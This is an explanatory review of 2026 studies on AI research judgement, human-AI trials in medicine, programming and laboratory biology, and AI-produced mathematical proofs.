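Journals' choices of what to publish reveal more about quality, because some journals are much more selective than others. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, a March study which they extended in May, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) tested whether models could learn from these choices. They see scientific judgement as an example of what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge. Individual reviewers disagree and can't fully explain their standards, but thousands of their decisions together may contain a pattern.

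They sorted journals in eight social sciences into four tiers, from exceptional to limited. They then turned articles published after June 2025 into short pitches containing the research question and the theory, with the methods, results, authors and journal removed. The task was to predict the journal's tier from the pitch. The tiers were equally common, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. They trained their own models on about 2,100 to 5,600 other pitches in each field, labelled with the correct tier.

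In management, they also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members and 174 junior researchers.

| Judge of the management pitches | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average of 11 leading models, without this training | 31.1% |
| Best of the 11, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.8% |
| Individual expert, on average | 36.2% |
| Majority of the junior researchers | 40.8% |
| Majority of the experts | 41.6% |
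| Best trained model | 59.2% |

The majority figures leave out pitches on which the vote was tied. In the other fields, the best trained model's accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. The trained models were also more confident when they were right. Across the eight fields, they averaged 94.6% accuracy on the tenth of pitches they were most confident about, while the experts' confidence was unrelated to whether they were right.

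The best trained model in management was tiny by current standards, with 4 billion parameters. Its advantage over the experts resembles that of Meehl's formulas over clinicians, since it applied one standard consistently while the experts agreed on a pitch's tier barely more often than chance. This doesn't show that the model is a better judge of research. The experts had to guess where a paper had appeared without reading its methods and results, which heavily influence a journal's decision. They were working from a kind of summary they don't normally use, and they had not studied thousands of labelled examples first.

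The trained models may also have learned cues unrelated to quality, such as which topics the top journals favour. Gong and colleagues reply that the same models did no better than chance before training, although they had probably read about journal prestige. But training could have taught them these cues as well as signs of quality. A test with shortened pitches gave mixed evidence. With much of the wording removed, the larger GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, while the smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%.

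The leading models' 31% understates how well they could judge ideas. Many tended to avoid low ratings, and six of the 11 never put a pitch in the lowest tier. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier. When Gong and colleagues instead asked models which of two pitches was better, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 77.3% of the time and GPT-5.2 78.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on the journal data scored 84.3%. Without special training, then, leading models could often tell which of two ideas was better but could not accurately rate either one by the journals' standards.

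### Agreeing with safety researchers

Choosing between two proposals was harder when the standard was expert preference. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write AI safety research proposals. Experienced safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final benchmark kept only pairs on which the researchers reported strong confidence, and a model has to pick the proposal they preferred in each pair.

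Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would agree with these labels 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The benchmark has only 92 pairs, so the margin of error is about ten points either way. The model therefore trailed the researchers, but its score is only weak evidence that it did better than chance.

Models may have done worse at comparing safety proposals than social science pitches because the paired proposals differed less. One model wrote all the safety proposals, so they are probably more alike than articles from journals of different tiers. Many proposals in this field concern risks from future systems, so nobody will know for years whose preferences were right.

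### When somebody carries out the ideas

Chenglei Si and colleagues compared research ideas from language models with ideas from expert researchers, and reviewers who did not know the source rated the AI ideas as more novel. When researchers then carried out ideas from the study, the AI ideas' advantage disappeared, according to Kanke, or narrowed, according to Zhong and colleagues. On either account, the reviewers had overrated the AI ideas. The same could happen with any test that judges only proposals, including TASTE and the review in IdeaTaste.

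In Kanke's rTaste, six models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed small follow-up experiments, five at a time. Before any of the five ran, the model stated how likely each was to pass a threshold the model had set, and ranked them by how worthwhile it thought they were. Another AI agent then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked lowest, and three AI models audited the results.

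The auditors judged 194 of the experiments to be sound, valuable and new. Of these, 73 also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. Models often had the same idea. For example, one paper described a faster way to generate text and argued in its appendix that the method was correct. The four larger models each worked on this paper twice, once alone and once as a team, and all eight times the first experiment they wrote down was the same check of that argument.

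The models were worse at choosing among their own ideas. Their top choice was the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke found no evidence that it was a better guide than the experiment the model had written first. Their forecasts beat a simple base rate but were not measurably more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had read only the paper and the five proposals. The time spent searching the literature and studying the code therefore had no clear benefit.

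Passing a threshold turned out to be a poor sign that an experiment was good. Four proposals tested whether a model's own errors do more harm than random errors of the same size, and the AI reviewers thought all four results supported the idea. Three passed because they had required a difference of five percentage points, while the fourth had required eight and failed.

rTaste had no human researchers or judges. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol served as contestants, experimenters and auditors. Human researchers might not have ranked the experiments any better. The study covered only seven papers, so it could have missed a modest benefit from the models' rankings.

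### Why the results differ

The tests cover different parts of research taste and use different standards. Only TasteVal gave models results to learn from as they worked.

| Test | What the model does | Standard | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal (Jaffe and Sherburn) | Designs and interprets a series of experiments | Score on hidden data | Best model 2.3 times as fast as the best experts |
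| The Tasteful Agent (Pan and colleagues) | Picks one of two directions | Which direction succeeded | 59.7%, where guessing gives 25% |
| rTaste (Kanke) | Proposes and ranks experiments | Experimental results, as judged by AI auditors | Rankings of little proven value |
| IdeaTaste (Zhong and colleagues) | Writes research proposals | Papers published later | 18% of the human level on ideas |
| Journal tiers (Gong and colleagues) | Rates pitches | Tier of the journal | 31% for leading models, 42% for experts, 59% after training |
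| TASTE (Baig and colleagues) | Picks one of two proposals | Preferences of safety researchers | 60%, against 77% for people |

Feedback probably explains much of the contrast between the tests. Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments in a typical TasteVal run and could use each result to correct its thinking. In rTaste it had to rank its experiments before any of them ran. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra also took part in both tests, so the contrast is not due to one test using weaker models. Performance in TasteVal fell by about half when the model had no score to work with, though that result was not statistically significant. Kahneman and Klein would expect something similar of people, since quick and clear feedback is one of their conditions for trusting intuition.

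The standard used to judge answers also affects the results. A model with better judgement than the research community would score higher for it in TasteVal but could lose marks in IdeaTaste or TASTE, where the right answer is whatever people chose. A model that had learned only the community's habits could predict journal tiers well but be no help in finding a neglected problem. Some of the remaining differences probably come from the models, since IdeaTaste used mostly small ones and the journal study used models from the spring.

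None of the six tests scores the choice of a research problem by its eventual results. Kanke's test comes closest because it ran both the low-ranked and the top-ranked experiments, but each had at most 45 minutes on a single chip, and it can take years to learn whether a research programme was worth starting.

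## Trials that put people and AI to work together

In the tests of research taste, AI systems worked alone or with other AI systems. In ordinary use, a person decides what to ask, which answers to believe and what to do next, so the result depends on that person's judgement as well as the system's.

A randomised trial can measure what people and AI achieve together. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, then compare the results. Because chance decides who gets the AI, the two groups should be about equally skilled and motivated, so a large difference in results is probably due to the AI. The group without AI normally keeps its usual resources, such as search engines and textbooks, so the trial measures what AI adds to those.

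Some researchers also test the AI system alone on the same cases. If a person with AI does worse than the AI alone, the final decision left out useful information that the system could provide.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmarks, also led a trial of medical chatbots at the University of Oxford. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 British adults to imagine they were ill. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

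Three groups of participants used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A fourth group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

When the models received the full scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. The group without chatbots was about as good at choosing a course of action as the people who used them, and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

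Some of the models' knowledge was lost before they answered. The table shows how often each model mentioned a relevant condition.

| Model | Given the full scenario | In conversation with a user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Command R+ did worst of the three models when tested alone and best in conversation with users, although the margins of error are wide enough that chance could explain its lead in conversation. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the user's first message left out important information, and only seven of those users mentioned further symptoms later. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two users sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, and one was told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

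Users also dropped correct conditions when they chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Users' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking suggestions at random would have given about 34%, so users were only slightly better than chance at choosing the correct ones.

The chatbots were at fault as well as the users. Doctors ask about symptoms because they don't expect patients to know which ones matter. A chatbot that gives advice without asking for missing details lacks part of a doctor's skill, and a test that supplies the whole scenario can't detect this.

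The models' exam scores were also largely unrelated to how well people did with the models. Bean and colleagues picked 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on them while its users scored below 20%. The researchers then replaced the participants with an AI system that played the patient. These simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their results were only weakly related to people's choices of action and unrelated to the conditions people named. Benchmarks that use AI to play the user may therefore miss the same problems.

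The trial ran in late 2024, and all three models are now old. Newer models may ask better questions, but higher exam scores alone would be poor evidence that they do.

### Clinicians with AI help

Early trials of doctors working with AI had mixed results, even though doctors should be better than patients at telling a model what matters and at spotting bad advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own.

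Another trial tested patient management, which depends more on judgement because it involves weighing up tests and treatments. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 practising physicians worked through five cases in 2023 and 2024, with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

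Later results are more favourable to AI help. *AI Consilium* reports a 2026 trial in which doctors diagnosed better with AI, whether they got its opinion before or after forming their own. Reviews of many studies, also from 2026, found that clinicians with AI do better on average than those without it on several measures of diagnosis, though the benefit varies in size and many of the studies have a risk of bias. In a rheumatology trial reported in MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), a system certified in the European Union saved time on each case but did not improve accuracy.

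An improvement in average accuracy can hide new mistakes, because a doctor may abandon a correct answer when the AI disagrees. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) could detect such mistakes because physicians answered 16 questions, saw a model's answer and its sources, and then kept or changed their own. But every physician went through the same steps, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look at the questions.

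All of these studies used written cases or questions, except possibly the rheumatology trial, and none followed what happened to patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, followed patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma, to use the clinics' electronic records with or without GPT-4o built in. The system read the officer's notes during the consultation and displayed advice automatically, so officers didn't have to come up with questions.

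Experts reviewed the records of 2,000 consultations. The odds that the officer had recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with AI, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

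The better decisions may still have had value, but about 98% of patients in each group avoided treatment failure, which left little room for improvement. Agweyu and colleagues report an estimate that detecting a modest effect on rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. Patients' health is the most important outcome, but it can be a very insensitive measure of a clinician's judgement.

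Experts also reviewed 1,000 cases in the trial in which the system had displayed its most serious warning, and judged 92% of its advice to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the officer's response was justified in just 28.4%. Some officers may have had good reasons that they didn't write down, since they had seen the patient and the experts had not. Still, the main problem in these cases seems to have been that officers relied on the AI too little.

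### Experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran in early 2025. The 16 programmers who took part had worked on their software projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

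Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting cuts in time of 39% and 38% respectively.

Screen recordings showed that when they used AI, the programmers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well, and they said it did not use important unwritten knowledge about the project. Such knowledge might include why earlier contributors had built something in an odd way.

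The result applied to experts working on large, mature projects averaging more than a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues cite earlier trials in which people did assigned programming tasks faster with AI, by 56% in one trial and 21% in another. One of those tasks was to build a basic web server, which requires no knowledge of an existing project and resembles much of the training data.

The 19% figure is now out of date. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning programmers (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Neither result was statistically significant. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit of AI.

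The main reason is that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they did not submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

Withholding tasks like these can hide a large effect. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI makes no difference to eight of them but cuts the other two to one hour each, saving 18 hours out of 100. If the programmer withholds those two from the trial, the measured saving will be zero.

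It has become hard to measure how long a task takes, because programmers now start an AI agent on one task and work on another while they wait. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to do tedious work without AI. It is considering running shorter trials with better pay, using set tasks, or assigning each person to use AI for all their tasks or none. The last option would stop people from choosing which tasks to submit, but those who dislike working without AI could still decline to take part.

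METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed programmers up materially. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates from the amount of code written at Anthropic that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output there, though others at METR disagree. Faster individuals may also create work for other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that individual gains persisted in records from 22,000 developers, but code review time and bugs per developer grew several times faster than those gains. The developers were not randomly assigned to use AI, so other changes at their companies may explain part of the pattern.

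### Virology on paper and in the laboratory

Biology allows an unusually close comparison between a written test of practical knowledge and a trial of practical work. The Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting, 172 of which require looking at images, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Virologists wrote the questions, which cover practical knowledge that people usually learn by working in a lab.

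In 2025 the leading model, OpenAI's o3, outscored 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialities. The virologists averaged only 22%, partly because they had to pick out every true statement in a list, and no false ones, to get a question right. Someone who judged 78% of the statements correctly would get a question with six independent statements right less than a quarter of the time. The virologists could look things up but couldn't ask a colleague.

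With AI, beginners could beat the virologists' average. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, had ten people without a science background answer questions from this and other biology tests, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. On the virology test they scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without. But on several of the tests, the models alone did better than people with AI. On LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, the best model scored 60.5% and people with AI scored 42.2%. People with AI did better on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, scoring 27.8% to the best model's 21.1%, but that result is less reliable because some participants found the questions posted online.

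In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site tested whether AI would help beginners as much in a real laboratory (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. They worked for eight weeks without human guidance, and assessors judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

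Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

The partial results favour AI. On the easiest of the core tasks, growing cells, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also generally got further through the tasks. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI probably helped somewhat, but much less than one might expect from its virology score.

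Experts had expected more participants to succeed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The 17 virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%, while people with a record of accurate forecasting predicted 8% and 16%. The virologists may have forgotten how much of their skill they never learned from written instructions, but there were so few of them that the difference could be chance.

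The contrast between the test and the trial fits the distinction Collins and Evans make between interactional expertise and the ability to do the work. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which suggests that watching someone do the work taught them things that text did not. But growing cells, which experts had expected to depend heavily on tacit skill, was easier for beginners than predicted. On another task, the models often gave wrong information, so a lack of hand skills was not the only problem.

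### What a poor joint result can mean

A disappointing trial may reflect a weakness in the person, the interface or the model. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have given a model evidence of what was going wrong. They may not have known that a photograph would help, or the interface may not have encouraged uploads. Hong and colleagues found no sign that people who used AI more did better at growing cells.

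The trials were also too short to show how months or years of using AI would affect people. The laboratory participants had four hours of training in using AI, and METR's programmers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. Longer experience could teach people when to trust a model, but it could also weaken their own skills, a risk that Agweyu and colleagues raise for clinicians who rely on AI for a long time.

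Four new leading models came out during the laboratory trial, according to one of its researchers, writing for METR (2026). The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. The researcher proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check whether quicker benchmarks still predict anything about real use. Each trial would still lag behind the newest models, but repeated trials could show whether people's results improve along with the models' scores.

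Researchers could separate the possible causes by changing one thing at a time, giving some participants more training, others a system that asks them questions, and others a stronger model. The most informative addition might be a group that gets help from a human expert through the same chat window. Neither the Oxford trial nor the laboratory trial had such a group. If beginners in the laboratory still failed with a virologist answering their messages, the failures with AI would be weak evidence about whether the model had a virologist's knowledge. If they succeeded, the difference between the two groups would show how much worse the model was than an expert at guiding someone else.

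## Landmark results in mathematics and science

In the second half of 2026, AI systems settled several questions that specialists had worked on for decades, which seemed to refute any claim that their expertise was shallow. Like case reports in medicine, and unlike trials, these individual results can prove that a success is possible but can't show how often to expect one.

The pace surprised people who follow the field closely. Bill Gasarch and Lance Fortnow, who write the blog Computational Complexity, are complexity theorists, who study how much computation problems require. On 1 September they agreed that AI might not solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven with a $1 million reward, "for a while". A week later, OpenAI announced a solution to one, as Gasarch (2026) recounts in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in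 a single day, and AI refuted three well-known hypotheses in computer science. In November, an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed.

### How the Exponential Time Hypothesis fell

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. Each puzzle has variables that can be true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find out whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to try, so each extra variable doubles the work. For 100 variables, there are about 10³⁰.

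Cleverer methods need fewer steps, but Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that the savings are limited. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) states their hypothesis as the claim that, for some number c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps. An algorithm might run in 2^(0.1n) steps, for example, but under the hypothesis no series of better algorithms could bring the multiplier of n arbitrarily close to zero.

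OpenAI's algorithm goes below any such limit. Apart from a much smaller factor, its running time is

2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

The O allows for a constant multiplier. The fraction log log n / √(log n) approaches zero extremely slowly as n grows, though it eventually falls below any c. With logarithms to base 2, it equals 1 for a puzzle with 65,536 variables and is still 0.13 for one with 2^10,000.

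The refutation has no practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables and conditions, which is more than any computer could store. The refutation still matters because researchers had assumed the hypothesis to show that many other problems are hard. Those conclusions may still be true, but the proofs that relied on the hypothesis no longer support them.

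Anthropic posted a separate refutation the day after OpenAI's announcement. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model wrote 14 million tokens in finding the core algorithm on 16 October, with no human input. Staff then worked with Claude on the presentation. The paper carries a label describing the text as mainly AI-generated and stating that humans understand "some parts".

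The Riemann proof involved much more human guidance. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician, had been interested in the problem since he was a student. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The result was about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

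| | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Who posed the problem | Impagliazzo and Paturi, 1999 | Bernhard Riemann, 1859 |
| Who found the answer | Internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic, separately | Alpöge, working with Claude |
| Who checked it | Lean; OpenAI also arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams to study its proof | Independent mathematicians, using several Lean checkers |
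| Who simplified it | Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, within days | Nobody, as of 24 November |

The two other hypotheses disproved in October concern 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network. The standard methods take about n² and n³ steps, and most experts believed that nobody could lower either exponent, but AI found a way to lower both.

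### The case for judgement

People who see judgement in the mathematical results can point to the size of the search. If there are ten reasonable next steps at each point in an argument, and a proof needs 30 steps, there are 10³⁰ possible paths. Lean can check whether a step is valid but not whether it is worth taking, and many valid steps lead nowhere. A model that finds a proof after 14 million tokens must have some way of favouring promising paths. This looks a lot like tacit pattern recognition. Chess masters have a similar advantage, because the first moves they consider are better.

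Anthropic has described an earlier search in which Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. None of the 650 ideas it tried worked. Sumner told it to try again, and over a day and a half it coordinated about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. They did not prove the hypothesis, but they found a new bound related to it. Sumner mostly contributed encouragement such as "keep going".

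The 650 failures can support either side. They are a tiny fraction of what Claude could have tried, so it must have been selective. But a mathematician with good taste might have rejected most of them without trying them, though nobody tested this. Like TasteVal, the second session also gave Claude numerical feedback to learn from.

Some AI results go beyond combining what was already in the literature. In 2016 Henry Yuen proved a theorem about repeated quantum games and left a stronger version open. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen says the AI proof of the stronger version starts where his paper stopped but overcomes the limitations of his strategy. A month earlier he had tried GPT-5.5 on the problem without success. Lucky counterexamples can explain only a minority of the results. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 78 counterexamples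 among the 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October.

AI has also succeeded where expert opinion was wrong. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch published a two-year-old draft on why people believed the 3SUM hypothesis. His reasons were that many people had tried and failed to find a faster method, and that he thought there wasn't one. Quanta Magazine describes a mathematical object that people had struggled to find, arguably because an influential 1996 paper said it could not exist. AI found it, and mathematicians now think the paper was wrong.

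A model that only repeated its field's opinions would probably not have gotten these results. But getting them may not have required suspecting that the experts were wrong. A system that can easily spend more time on a problem can try both to prove and to disprove a statement, then report whichever attempt works.

### How much the objections explain

Sceptics reply that other people had already chosen the problems, and the facts support them. Impagliazzo and Paturi posed theirs 27 years ago. Alpöge, who used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture in July, thanked another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, for suggesting it, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. A famous problem is certain to matter, and many failed approaches to it are on record. But fame does not make a problem easier, since it also means that very able people have tried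 to solve it.

AI may also need less judgement in choosing problems than a person does. Scientific American reports that most serious mathematicians would not even attempt the Riemann hypothesis because they think it would be a waste of time. A mathematician who chooses badly can lose ten years. If a bad choice uses up only a few days of a company's computing, the company can try thousands of problems and see which ones its AI can solve.

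OpenAI seems to have done something like this in October. Leech and colleagues say it gave the model about 4,000 problems. The company described 63% of its 372 results as full solutions, which is about 234, or 6% of the problems attempted. Another 27% of the results settled special cases. The company published the number of attempts, which partly answers sceptics' frequent complaint that developers hide their failures, but it released the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results.

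A 6% success rate is remarkable on problems that nobody else had solved, but it would be disastrous in a clinic, where a doctor can't discard the 94 wrong diagnoses out of every 100. In mathematics, a machine can pick out the successes. By 10 October, 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for advanced mathematics.

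Machine checking has its own limits, because somebody has to translate the theorem into Lean. A mistake in the translation could mean that the computer has checked a different theorem, as Gasarch (2026) explains in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Szeider compared the theorem with its Lean translation and found that the translation correctly states the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound.

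The objection about checking is partly right, because checkable results make failed attempts easy to discard and give developers a reward to train on. But a check at the end of a search does not explain how the model found a correct result in so few attempts.

Claude Fable 5's results strongly support the objection that success in one field need not carry over to others. The model helped to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, but it failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index and scored below radiologists on RadLE 2.0 when scoring took confidence into account. Human expertise is uneven too, and a mathematician who can't read an X-ray can still have sound judgement in mathematics. This unevenness is a reason not to treat the proofs as evidence of expertise in medicine or law, but it doesn't weaken a claim of expertise in mathematics.

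In mathematics, one landmark result is enough to refute the claim that AI can only do shallow work. Showing competence across the field requires a success rate on a known set of problems and evidence about work other than proofs, such as choosing questions, building theories and explaining results.

### Two experts on P versus NP

P versus NP is perhaps the most famous problem that AI has not solved. Fortnow illustrates it with the task of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, since it contains only 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows how to find such a group significantly faster than by trying every possible one. If P ≠ NP, no efficient method exists for this problem or for tens of thousands of equivalent ones.

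Fortnow and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson both believe that P ≠ NP, but they disagree about how close a proof is. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* on 25 November that he felt "in my bones, for the first time ever" that a proof was not far away.

Results from the same week had changed Aaronson's mind. Proving P ≠ NP requires showing that every possible efficient algorithm fails. Computer scientists call a proof that no algorithm can beat a certain limit a lower bound, and strong ones had been very hard to find. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had considered it a warm-up for the main problem since the late 1970s. A day later, OpenAI proved that the exponent for multiplying large matrices is exactly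 2.25. Aaronson had never expected such a lower bound to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

Eight days after Aaronson's post, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow repeated his prediction that he will not see a proof resolving P versus NP in his lifetime "by man or machine". He takes AI's abilities seriously, and in an earlier post on the same blog, *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he had given up predicting what it would prove next. But he thinks P versus NP needs new techniques that AI won't find on its own, and he compares using language models on it to many cavemen working together to reach the moon. A proof would have to rule out, among other things, every possible setting of a neural network's weights, and nobody really understands why neural networks work as well as they do.

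A reader objected that proving the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, also required ruling out every denser arrangement. Mathematicians eventually proved it with techniques that did not exist when Kepler posed it.

Neither man has the kind of experience that Kahneman and Klein think intuition requires. No one has ever proved P ≠ NP, so no one has had feedback on what it looks like when a proof is near. Similar forecasts also have a poor record. In January, Gasarch thought the Unique Games Conjecture, about which problems stay hard even when an approximate answer will do, was 10 to 20 years from a proof, but it was in OpenAI's October release. In 2022, Fortnow thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, and he admits he failed to imagine it finding the proofs itself. In all these recent mistakes, the forecasters underestimated AI, which is some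 reason to lean towards Aaronson. But they were forecasting other problems, and P versus NP could be much harder than any of them.

### Mathematicians on AI's taste

It has become hard to argue that AI solves only minor problems. In May, Gasarch suggested that interesting AI results might be rare. In August, OpenAI solved ten more problems, and he found all ten interesting. He also rejected the complaint that AI relies on known mathematics, since he suspects that 99% of all theorems do. But if people give a model its problems, these results are little evidence of its own sense of what matters.

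Mathematicians have been much harsher about the writing. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent much of her career trying to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, read OpenAI's proof the night it came out. She called the paper impossible to read without AI help, in messages her husband quotes in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She said it cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied, and that many of the citations were irrelevant. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that an attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof, Alpöge's own project, ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

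Poor writing matters to the question of expertise because explaining something well takes judgement. The writer has to know which steps are routine, which contain the main idea, and what will surprise a reader. OpenAI now describes its manuscripts as "raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and has asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

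Some of the problem may be easy to fix, since Fortnow got a clearer version of the Unique Games proof by asking Claude to rewrite it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), he points out that people's first drafts are often messy too. As a graduate student in 1985, he spent many hours checking every step of a difficult manuscript. When he began presenting it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition behind the proof, and Fortnow had nothing to say. A person can therefore verify a proof without understanding it, and a clearer write-up does not guarantee that the writer has found the central idea.

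Moshkovitz's other criticism is about the mathematics. The proof relies on a new and complicated recursive construction, which she called "alien craziness". She still thinks there may be a proof based on a construction she would find natural. If somebody finds one and it is shorter or also solves other problems, her taste will have been a sign of a better proof that the model missed. If nobody does, her preference may only reflect what mathematicians are used to.

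## How to build a test of depth

A computer cannot check most professional judgement line by line, the way it can check a mathematical proof. Collecting difficult questions is therefore not enough to test judgement. The test's builders also have to decide exactly which judgement they want to test, find real cases that call for it, and choose what to compare the answers with.

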